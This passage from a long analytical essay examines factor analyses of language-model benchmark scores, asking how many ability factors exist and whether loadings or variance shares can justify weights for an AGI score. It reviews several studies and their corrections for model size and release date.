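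Twelve tests in the 2024 data have an average correlation of 0.73. An equally weighted sum of their standardised scores captures about 75% of their total variance, and the first principal component must capture at least as much. The bifactor model gives 65.6% for the same table because it assigns part of the shared variance to the narrower factor. The gap between this figure and the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that the general factor grew stronger between the two studies.

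A third measure divides the general factor's variance by the common variance instead of the total. In the 2024 study, the general factor accounts for 7.87 of the 12 units of variance. If the six knowledge and reading tests all had the average loading of 0.50 on the narrower factor, that factor would account for 1.5 units, and the general factor would account for 84% of the variance the two factors explain. A fourth measure, omega, was 0.94 for the 2024 data, against the mid to high 0.80s for human intelligence batteries. This omega is the right figure to compare with the students' 0.998.

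The drop from 85% to 66% between the preprint and the published study could come from the removal of near-copies, from different tests, or from the bifactor model, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Small samples make comparisons even less reliable. In Krakauer's four-benchmark battery, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards.

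### What one factor implies for weights

An analyst can convert the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues published into factor-score weights or into loading weights, which are each benchmark's loading divided by the sum of the loadings.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Loading weight | Factor-score weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 10.9% | 20.5% |
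| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 | 10.7% | 14.8% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 0.875 | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.834 | 9.7% | 6.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.825 | 9.5% | 6.2% |
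| τ-Bench | Conversational agent tasks | 0.818 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 0.768 | 8.9% | 4.5% |

The loading weights are almost equal. The factor-score weight for GPQA Diamond is more than four times that for Humanity's Last Exam, but using the factor-score weights would hardly change a ranking. By Rozeboom's formula, the weighted total would correlate with a plain average at about 0.996. Averaging the standardised scores is therefore the simplest defensible way to rank models on this battery.

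Both sets of weights depend on which abilities the ten benchmarks test, so they don't measure how much each ability should count. Three of the benchmarks involve writing code or working at a command line, so programming gets 31% of the loading weight and 37% of the factor-score weight. Long-term memory storage gets no weight because none of the benchmarks tests it.

Weighting by factor shares doesn't help either. With a single factor, that factor gets 100% of the weight. The 2024 bifactor model gives about 84% to the general factor and 16% to knowledge and reading combined, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give 10% to general knowledge and another 10% to reading and writing. Someone building an AGI score from the bifactor result would still have to divide the 84% among reasoning, mathematics and everything else, and the factor analysis gives no basis for doing so.

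## Leaderboard studies that find several factors

Several factors look more useful than one for dividing up an AGI score, because each could stand for an ability. But the studies that find several disagree on how many there are. One reports three, another eight, and a third reports one large dimension and a doubtful second.

### Three factors in 29 early models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, ran what they believed was the first analysis of this kind. They used scores on 27 of the 34 tasks in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a collection of tests that its creators had run on models from many companies. They dropped some tasks that had missing scores or no clear link to a cognitive ability.

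The 29 models all predate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The earliest are the first versions of GPT-3, from May 2020, and the latest are two test versions of Cohere's Command model, from January 2023.

The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. To decide how many factors to keep, the researchers used the Hull method, which adds factors until the improvement in fit no longer justifies the extra complexity. It suggested three. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis with an oblique rotation, so the factors could correlate, and named the results comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Here are some of the loadings:

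| Test | What it asks for | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Summaries of news articles | 0.91 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible continuation of a scene | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| The Pile | Prediction of the next piece of text | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers that avoid common misconceptions | −0.15 | −0.06 | 1.03 |
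| BBQ | Answers that avoid social stereotypes | −0.02 | −0.06 | 1.01 |
| CivilComments | Detection of toxic comments | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| bAbI | Simple deductions | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| LSAT | Law-school admission puzzles | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.46 |

Much of this makes sense, but the two highest loadings on reasoning belong to the tests of truthfulness and social bias, and toxicity detection is close behind. A test that actually requires deduction, bAbI, is split almost evenly between reasoning and comprehension. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to work out its answers on the spot to avoid stereotypes and misconceptions, instead of repeating what it has stored. (A loading above 1 is possible here because, when factors correlate, loadings are regression weights and not plain correlations.)

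The fit was poor, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one in which nothing correlates, was 0.70. A perfect score is 1, and analysts usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures the remaining misfit, was 0.26, against a usual limit of about 0.08. The three-factor model scored 0.61 on the Tucker–Lewis index, well below the 0.814 of the one-factor model that Ilić and Gignac rejected.

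With almost as many tasks as models, poor fit is not surprising, and a large share of explained variance doesn't mean much either. The three factors together explain 82% of the variance, but the three largest components would capture roughly a third even in a table of random numbers with 29 rows and 27 columns.

As a check, the researchers ran a Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with small samples and estimates the number of factors itself. It also found three factors, with similar loadings, although it left the LSAT out of all of them. This makes it less likely that the three factors result from the choice of estimation method. But both analyses used the same 29 models, so the check can't show whether other models would give the same factors.

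### Factors that depend on one or two models

The published factor scores suggest another explanation for the odd loadings, which is that two models dominate the reasoning factor. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 3.58 standard deviations above the mean on reasoning, and text-davinci-002 scored 3.11. The next model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored between −0.60 and −0.01. Those two OpenAI models account for about 78% of the factor's variance, based on the sum of squared scores.

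So the reasoning factor mostly separates two closely related models from the other models. Both are versions of the largest InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and then tuned with human ratings. Any test on which those two did unusually well will load on the factor, whatever the test measures. That could be why the social-bias test correlated at 0.97 with school word problems. The training may well have improved the two models' answers about stereotypes and arithmetic for different reasons.

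Similarly, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 on the language modelling factor and accounts for 56% of its variance. The comprehension scores are spread more evenly.

The factors may still be meaningful, since the two davinci models may have been the only ones in the sample that could reason to any useful degree. But a factor that depends on two related models could reflect either their reasoning ability or other traits shared by models OpenAI trained in 2022.

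### Turning the three shares into weights

Burnell and colleagues wanted to shorten benchmark collections by picking a few tasks for each ability. They didn't propose weights for an AGI score, but anyone can turn their variance shares into factor-share weights.

The study lists the shares as 33% for factor 1, 31% for factor 2 and 17% for factor 3. Elsewhere it labels factor 1 comprehension, factor 2 language modelling and factor 3 reasoning. Taken literally, the labels and shares give weights of 41% for comprehension, 38% for language modelling and 21% for reasoning, after rescaling the shares to total 100%.

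The published shares for reasoning and language modelling are almost certainly swapped. Only four of the 27 tasks load heavily on language modelling, and the squares of all 27 loadings on it add up to 4.1 units of variance, or 15% of the total. That is too little for a share of 31%. When factors correlate, each share also includes part of the overlap with the others. Recalculating the shares from the published loadings and correlations gives 33% for comprehension, 31% for reasoning and 17% for language modelling. These are the published figures with the last two swapped, probably because one table sorts the factors by size and the others don't.

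The corrected weights are therefore 41% for comprehension, 38% for reasoning and 21% for language modelling. The swap affects rankings. The better of the two versions of Meta's OPT scored 0.50 on comprehension, −0.33 on reasoning and 0.97 on language modelling, while the larger Cohere Command model scored 1.40, 0.50 and −0.46. With the literal weights they nearly tie, at 0.51 for OPT and 0.50 for Command. With the corrected weights, OPT gets 0.28 and Command gets 0.67.

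Even the corrected weights are hard to defend as a definition of AGI. They give a fifth of the total to language modelling, which here means predicting the next piece of text in tweets, web pages and other samples, plus a test of grammar. Hendrycks and colleagues have no such ability on their list, and it is hard to see why it should make up a fifth of general intelligence. Language modelling also correlated at −0.50 with instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, so turning a raw text predictor into a useful assistant would tend to lower its score on this part of the measure.

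The weights also follow the mix of tasks in HELM. The Bayesian analysis assigned 13 tasks to comprehension, nine to reasoning and four to language modelling, the same order as the weights. Burnell and colleagues warn that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks, and that HELM may measure only three abilities although its creators meant it to cover many more.

### Eight factors in 44 benchmarks

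Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found the most factors, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They compiled scores for 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 public benchmarks, averaging each score over three prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the answers on the 19 benchmarks that ask for free text, such as summaries.

They used principal axis factoring, as Haznitrama and colleagues did, but chose the number of factors with the Kaiser rule and a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance. That gave eight factors, which they rotated with varimax.

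To name the factors, they gave language models a list of the benchmarks with the strongest loadings on each, along with descriptions, and asked for a label that would describe a skill. The researchers then edited the suggestions. The eight names are:

- general language understanding
- entailment and bias
- long-document comprehension
- truthful instruction-following
- specialised question answering
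- social and ethical judgement
- precision and fidelity
- graduate-level reasoning

Maimon and colleagues say that the labels are only descriptions and don't affect the loadings. That is true of their own calculations, but an AGI score assigns weights to named abilities, so the labels would matter there.

The benchmark results only weakly support some of the named skills. Nine benchmarks have loadings of at least 0.78 on general language understanding. The strongest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, for toxicity detection, so that factor explains only about 14% of the differences between models on that benchmark. Equal weights would give each of the eight skills 12.5%. Weights based on variance would be very different, because the strongest loadings account for 6.0 units of variance on general language understanding and only 0.5 on social and ethical judgement.

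One factor, truthful instruction-following, again has an outlier. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on it, which accounts for about 45% of the factor's variance among the 60 models.

Maimon and colleagues tested how stable the eight factors were. When they removed 30% of the models at random, the factors turned by less than 14 degrees, and removing any one benchmark turned them by at most 2.4 degrees. With six or seven factors instead of eight, some skills merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight remained, turning by at most 26 degrees, and the extra ones were redundant. These results suggest that the eight-factor solution doesn't depend on any single benchmark. They don't show that eight is the right number, and the researchers say they are not claiming a uniquely correct one.

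They used the factors in several ways, including to identify redundant benchmarks and to estimate a new model's results on all 44 benchmarks from its scores on 12. A sentiment test and HellaSwag added almost nothing that the other benchmarks didn't already measure, while TruthfulQA and GPQA, a graduate-level science test, added more. When the estimates were tested on 20 models, the error was unusually large only for bloomz-1b7, a small model.

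When the researchers fitted the factors to 48 earlier models, the average squared error of the estimates was 0.10 for those models and 0.32 to 0.42 for newer ones. They conclude that the newer models mostly moved within the same space of skills. That conclusion is optimistic, because the error was three or four times as large. Weights calculated from the older models would probably need regular updating.

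Maimon and colleagues also compared the skills with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For the 13 models with both kinds of score, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A plain average of the benchmark scores did better, at about 0.86, and one question-answering benchmark on its own reached 0.97. They argue that Arena voters reward fluent, confident answers and overlook precision and hard reasoning, so a score that matches the ratings more closely isn't necessarily a better measure. That's plausible, but it means this comparison gives no reason to prefer the eight skills to a plain average.

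When they repeated the work with principal component analysis, the average of the components correlated at only 0.28 with the Arena ratings. This may be partly because later components are usually contrasts, with positive weights on some tests and negative weights on others. Averaging them doesn't measure overall ability.

### One general dimension and a "Claudiness" dimension

The most interesting result in Epoch AI's analysis is a contrast of that kind. Epoch took the data behind its single-number capability index, kept only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, filled in the missing scores, and ran a principal component analysis.

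The first component captured about half the variance, and all of its published weights are positive. Rescaling the twelve largest to add up to 100% gives GPQA Diamond 9.8% and the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath 6.2%, compared with 8.3% each under equal weighting. Using this component to weight an AGI score is hardly different from taking a plain average of whatever benchmarks are in the table.

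Parallel analysis showed that the second component was borderline and that the rest looked like noise. These are the second component's largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
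| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The analyst first read the component as being good at agentic tasks (those a model carries out over many steps) and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" and took it as weak evidence that developers have to work on abilities one at a time.

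The second component describes a difference between two companies' products. It can't supply weights for an AGI score as it stands, because a model would lose points for getting better at mathematics or understanding videos. The analyst could rotate the two components into two mostly positive ones, as in the earlier example with arithmetic and vocabulary tests, but a borderline component would then determine much of the weighting.

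The first component's share of the variance, one half, is also hard to compare with other studies. Replacing a missing score with the average of similar models' scores removes some of the variation specific to individual models, which probably makes the general dimension look somewhat stronger than it is.

### Why the count runs from one to eight

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the number of factors:

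| Study | Models | Tests | Retention rule | Rotation | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser | None | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | None needed | 1 |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | Parallel analysis | None | 1, plus a borderline second |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Oblique | 3 |
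| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser and 85% of variance | Varimax | 8 |

With five tests, the Kaiser rule retains a second component only if it explains more than 20% of the total variance. In Krakauer's battery, the first component explained 90% and the second 7%, so only the first met the threshold. With 44 tests, the threshold is 2.3%.

The Kaiser count can therefore rise when someone adds more tests of the same kinds. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If these values held exactly for 16 benchmarks, four in each category, the first component would capture 72% of the variance and the next three would each have an eigenvalue of 0.65, so the Kaiser rule would keep one component. With 44 benchmarks, eleven in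 each category, the first component would still capture 71%, but the next three would each have an eigenvalue of 1.42, so the rule would keep four.

Parallel analysis would give a different answer for the same 44 benchmarks. If there were 60 models, the second-largest eigenvalue in a table of random numbers would be close to 3, so a real component of 1.42 would not survive. That could explain part of the gap between one factor and eight in the two studies that both used principal axis factoring. Parallel analysis doesn't always return one factor, though. In the data that Kearns analysed, it suggested five. (Kearns also writes that Burnell and colleagues used parallel analysis, but their own paper describes the Hull method.)

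The ten benchmarks in the 156-model study are mostly hard tests of science, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. The 44 benchmarks in Maimon and colleagues' study include film-review sentiment, paraphrase detection, summarisation and dialogue, so models can differ in more ways.

The ADeLe Team (2026) attributes the conflicting factor counts to narrow sets of benchmarks and to models that change from year to year. Once every model has an ability, for example, that ability no longer appears as a factor. ADeLe rates test questions by the abilities they require, and it replaces factor analysis with a list of 18 abilities chosen in advance. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-authored the 2023 three-factor study, also worked on ADeLe.

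The team adds that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three abilities and that their abilities are uneven. This doesn't follow, because the number of factors is the number of ways in which models differ from one another, which may be much smaller than the number of abilities they have. If every model is strong on knowledge and weak on memory, for example, a single factor can still account for the differences between them.

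*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a more recent analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fitted four factors to a table that also included human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. One factor, named "Legacy QA", covers older question-answering tests, including BoolQ and OpenBookQA, which both had loadings of 0.72 or more on comprehension in the 2023 data. The eight benchmarks that define Legacy QA most purely have no scores from models released after mid-2024, when most models already got about 90% on them. So part of the comprehension factor, which received 41% of the weight in the 2023 data, now looks like a group of nearly solved tests.

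The table in that analysis is only 6% full, and repeated runs settled on different sets of factors. The runs agreed only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people on every skill and that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. Three factors didn't give a consistent answer even with both assumptions.

Rotation doesn't change how many factors there are, but it changes whether one of them looks general. With an average correlation of 0.56 among 27 tasks, the first unrotated component of the 2023 data must capture at least 58% of the variance. A researcher who stopped before rotating could have reported one dominant dimension and a couple of smaller ones, much as Epoch AI did. The oblique rotation instead produced three factors with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

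The general factor is still visible in the correlations between the factors. Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and those two correlate at 0.22. A second-order factor that reproduced these correlations would have a loading of about 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling. General ability and comprehension would therefore be nearly the same thing in this sample, though estimates from only 29 models are imprecise. Maimon and colleagues' varimax rotation rules out this check because it forces their eight factors to be uncorrelated.

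Researchers name a factor by looking at the tests with the largest loadings on it, and the same test can load on factors with quite different names. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed answers to single questions from six benchmarks and chose three factors, partly because the result was easy to interpret. TruthfulQA dominated one of them, which the study named "misconception resistance".

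| Test | 2023 study of 29 models | Eight-factor study | 2026 study of single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Reasoning | Truthful instruction-following | Misconception resistance |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | Specialised question answering; precision and fidelity | Quantitative reasoning |
| HellaSwag | Comprehension | General language understanding | Procedural common sense |

Someone weighting reasoning would include TruthfulQA under the first interpretation and leave it out under the other two. GSM8K would count towards reasoning in two studies and mostly towards specialised knowledge in the other.

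Factor names can also change when later papers summarise a study. Maimon and colleagues describe the three factors from 2023 as linguistic understanding, reasoning and memorisation. In the original study, the third factor is next-word prediction, and there is no memorisation factor. Someone who took the names from the later summary could give memory a fifth of an AGI score based on tests that did not measure it.

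## Studies that separate ability from model size and release date

Tables of benchmark scores usually include models of different sizes and release dates. Larger and newer models tend to do better on every test, which is enough to make the scores correlate. A factor analysis that pools these models can therefore produce a strong first factor even if the tests measure unrelated abilities.

Here are invented scores for eight models on three tests. Models A to D came out two years before models E to H.

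| Model | Generation | Mathematics | Writing | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | Old | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| C | Old | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| D | Old | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| E | New | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| F | New | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| G | New | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| H | New | 80 | 80 | 20 |

The three tests are uncorrelated among the four old models and among the four new ones. Across all eight models, however, mathematics and writing correlate at 0.8, because the new models score 40 points higher on both. The first component captures 60% of the pooled variance, compared with 33% in either generation alone, which is the minimum for three tests. The pooled component weights mathematics and writing equally and gives memory no weight, because memory scores didn't improve between generations.

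Researchers can correct for this by estimating the typical score for a model of a given size or release date, subtracting it from the actual score, and correlating what is left (the residuals). Spearman similarly corrected his village children's results for age. In the table above, subtracting each generation's average reduces the correlation from 0.8 to zero.

Neither Burnell and colleagues nor Ilić and Gignac corrected for model size. Yet Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, and Ilić and Gignac's general factor also rose with size.

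### Correcting for size in 4,395 open models

Kearns made the correction on a much larger sample. He used BIG-Bench Hard results from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped accepting models in March 2025. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of varied tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater when researchers compiled it. One task is to spot sarcasm, and another is to keep track of objects that people swap with each other. The leaderboard had usable results for 19 of the subtasks, all multiple-choice.

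He dropped only the 181 models with incomplete results, which left 4,395 models ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The sample therefore probably still includes the near-copies that Ilić and Gignac tried to remove.

All the subtasks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. The lowest was 0.11, between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list. He then fitted a curve to each subtask that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count:

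score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(log size − b)))

Here c is the score from random guessing, b sets the model size at which scores start to climb, and a sets how steeply they climb. Model size explained 52% of the variance on the subtask that asks for the funniest way to alter a name, but only 12% on the subtask about lying.

When Kearns correlated the residuals from these curves, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue dropped by about a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis suggested five factors before the correction and six after it, though the sixth barely met the criterion.

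Size accounts for about a quarter of the average correlation between benchmarks. The residuals still have a positive manifold, and their average correlation of 0.48 is roughly what psychologists find between human cognitive tests. Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model scale therefore seems too strong. However, the correction may understate the effect of scale, because parameter count ignores how much data a developer trained the model on.

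### Building size into the factor model

Kearns also fitted factor models with five factors each. The simplest used the raw scores and no information about model size. Its first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.474).

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, changes two things. First, it transforms the scores to a logit scale, with an allowance for guessing. Second, it lets size influence the factors:

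transformed score = loading × (w × log size + remainder) + error

with one such loading term for each factor. Size isn't subtracted here. It is a cause of ability, and the remainder is whatever ability a model has beyond what its size would predict.

The structured model has three sizeable factors instead of one dominant factor. The first loads on simple counting and parsing tasks, and language models' scores on it start to rise at small sizes. The second loads on tasks like sarcasm and everyday causal judgement. The third loads on tasks with several steps to keep track of, and only the largest language models score high on it.

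Someone who weights an AGI score by factor shares would get quite different results from the two models, since the largest weight would fall from 72% to 41%. It's tempting to credit the correction for size. But Kearns also fitted a version that transformed the scores and left size out, and its factors were almost the same:

| Factor model | Scores transformed | Size included | Shares of common variance | R² with size, in the same order |
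|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | No | No | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 |
| Transformed only | Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 |
| Structured | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 |

The transformation evened out the factors, and including size barely changed them. The new factors are still related to size. One of the three in the structured model has an R² of 0.554, higher than the 0.474 of the factor that Kearns called a proxy for scale. Kearns relies on two indices that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters, and including size improved both. The models without size did slightly better on the indices of absolute fit. The comparative fit index for the transformed scores was 0.984 without size and 0.978 with it, and both values indicate a good fit.

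He then tested how well the structured model's factors predict results on a held-out subtask. For each of the 19 subtasks, he estimated the factors from the other 18, used the weakest 80% of models to learn how the factors relate to the held-out subtask, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for an existing method that uses principal components as its estimates of ability, and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone.

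The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, although they come from the same subtasks. A more sensitive paired test on the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, still not significant. The subtask on reasoning about schedules accounts for about 70% of the gap in average error. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

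Prediction from size alone was clearly the worst of the three. The factors, whatever they measure, help predict new results in a way that parameter count doesn't, so they are probably not just a proxy for size.

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) accounts for size in more detail. It assumes that a few skills drive performance on 12 benchmarks. Each skill depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the interaction between the two, plus an efficiency term for each model family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2. Models from two families can therefore have different skills even if they have the same size and amount of training text, because one company had better data or fine-tuning.

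Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give this approach a firmer statistical basis. They report that patterns specific to each skill describe the effect of scale better than one overall law. If so, scale helps some skills more than others, and a single correction for size can't remove its effect cleanly. However, the skills are partly assumed. To make them interpretable, the researchers specify in advance that some benchmarks measure only one skill, so the results can't show independently that mathematics and instruction-following are separate abilities.

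### Correcting for release date

Many companies no longer publish their models' sizes. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models, but he had release dates for all of them, from February 2019 to December 2025. He writes that pooling models is a problem because early ones are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything.

He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Release date explained between 47% of the variance (GSM8K, the school word problems) and 72% (GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science). Scores on MMLU rose by 9 points a year, and scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 34.

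He then repeated the principal component analysis on the residuals. The first component's share of variance fell from 90% to 77% with five benchmarks and 19 models, and from 93% to 81% with four benchmarks and 22 models. Every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, and parallel analysis still kept one component. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar correction on a newer leaderboard. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error on that drop included zero.

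A straight line may not remove the whole trend. Krakauer found that the best scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond followed an S-shaped curve over time, levelling off near the top. If several benchmarks followed such curves, part of the shared trend would remain in the residuals and inflate the 77%.

Correcting for model size and release date changes the first component's share of the variance more than it changes the weights. After the correction, the residuals on the five benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.71, and the pairwise correlations that Krakauer reports imply first-component weights of roughly 18% to 22% each. Before the correction, the weights were all close to 20%, so an analyst who wants one general dimension would get practically the same weights either way.

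### The first component period by period

Analysing each period separately also limits the effect of time. Krakauer divided the models into four periods according to how companies were building them, and repeated the analysis on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the programming test HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
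| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. In 2023 and early 2024, companies mostly followed the same approach, training larger models on more data, so the models improved at everything together. Later, he argues, they began to specialise. In the last period, the second component separates MATH from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. He suggests that it reflects the difference between models that work through long chains of reasoning before answering and models that rely on what they learned in training.

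That is plausible, but with only three to eight models per period, the fall is suggestive at best. A table with four rows of random numbers for four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of roughly 60%, so the 64% after September 2024 is about what chance would produce. Krakauer acknowledges that he couldn't run parallel analysis on that period. The earlier figures are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.73 among seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96.

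He also reports that the second component passes the Kaiser rule in the first and last periods. But the eigenvalues for four standardised tests must add up to 4, and his add up to about 6 in the first period and 5.3 in the last. On the right scale, the second eigenvalue is 0.83 in the first period and 1.41 in the last, so it passes only in the last.

The comparison between the two middle periods is slightly more reliable because parallel analysis found a significant first component in both. The component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% when Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, with seven models in each period. He argues that this can't be an effect of time, because models within a period came out only a few months apart. That is true of the April to September 2024 period, but the one before it lasted 13 months, when MATH scores were rising by 34 points a year. Some of the 92% therefore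 probably comes from the same time trend that he removed from the pooled data.

Ceiling effects could also explain part of the decline. Once most new models score above 90% on GSM8K and MMLU, the remaining differences between their scores are small and partly random, so the correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated the remainders. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He reads this as further evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor, with trade-offs such as one between knowledge and code. But arithmetic alone would produce that average. The first component is almost an equal average of the five tests, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero. If they add up to exactly zero and have equal variance, their average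 correlation must be −0.25.

His correction for release date is better evidence of some structure. After the correction, GSM8K and HumanEval correlate at 0.90, MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. Routine problem-solving and hard science do seem less closely related than they appear in a pooled table.

### Weights that change with the models in the table

If the general factor weakens over time, weights that depend on how many factors an analyst keeps will change too. An analyst working with the models of 2023 and early 2024 would have kept one component and given it all the weight. An analyst applying the Kaiser rule to the four models released from September 2024 onwards would have kept two and given the second more than a third of the weight. Deriving weights from only four models would be a bad idea, but the method doesn't prevent it.

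First-component weights are steadier when the benchmarks stay the same. As Krakauer added models to the four-benchmark table in order of release, all four weights stayed close to 25%, and the first component's share stayed above 90%. This pooled share hardly changed even as the shares within single periods fell, because most of the variation in the table came from the gap between the earliest and latest models.

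Adding a harder benchmark made the weights less stable. On five benchmarks, removing one of the 19 models rotated the first component by 1.9 degrees on average. Removing Claude 3 Opus rotated it by 0.3 degrees, and removing DeepSeek V3 rotated it by 5.6 degrees.

The largest change came when Krakauer added a sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, for which only nine models had complete results. HumanEval's entry in the first component was 0.20, while the entries for the knowledge and hard reasoning tests were between 0.44 and 0.47. Programming would get about 8% of the weight in that table, down from about 20% with five benchmarks. Krakauer suggests that models now hand procedural work to tools such as code interpreters, but his table has no information on tool use, and a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro could easily be chance in such a small sample.

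Similar changes appear within single benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) describes the meaning of principal components as "population-conditional" because it depends on which models are in the sample. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, the first component is overall ability, and the second separates an older generation of systems from a newer one. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the second component separates models that specialise in code from general-purpose ones. Neither second component would exist in a sample containing only one of the groups it separates.

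Weights from a pooled table also depend on the order in which developers solved problems. Suppose a third generation joins the eight invented models, with the same mathematics and writing scores as the second but with each memory score 40 points higher. Memory's weight in the first component rises from zero to 27%, although what counts as general intelligence presumably hasn't changed.

### Whether size and date are a nuisance

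Correcting for model size and release date makes sense if those variables distort the measurement. Mathematical and writing ability both improved between 2020 and 2025, and including that shared improvement is misleading if someone wants to know whether the two abilities go together. Similarly, a buyer choosing among models released in the same month gains nothing from knowing that all of them are better than GPT-3.

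But the trend also reflects real progress. Models A and E in the invented table have the same residuals, ten points below their generation's average on every test. A total based on residuals would therefore rate them as equally able, although E scores 60 and A scores 20 in two of the three subjects, mathematics and writing. Zhu similarly argues that newer models have better data, algorithms and fine-tuning, so correcting for release date removes real improvement along with any effect of the date itself.

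Correcting a model's score for size or release date is like adjusting a child's test score for age. An IQ score compares a child with others of the same age, which is the right way to find out whether a seven-year-old is ahead of her classmates, but it doesn't show whether she can do algebra. An AGI score is meant to measure what a system can do, as an algebra test would, so the scores themselves should not be corrected for size or date.

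An analyst could estimate the weights from correlations corrected for model size and release date, then apply them to uncorrected scores. The large gap between old and new models would then have less influence on how much each ability counts, but a better model would still get a higher total.

Correcting for model size makes the differences between models smaller, so measurement error accounts for more of what remains, and with 19 models the estimates are already imprecise. If larger models are better at everything because size improves one underlying ability, the correction also removes some of the ability the analyst is trying to measure. Kearns avoids this by treating size as a cause of ability in his structured model, but his factors then still track size.

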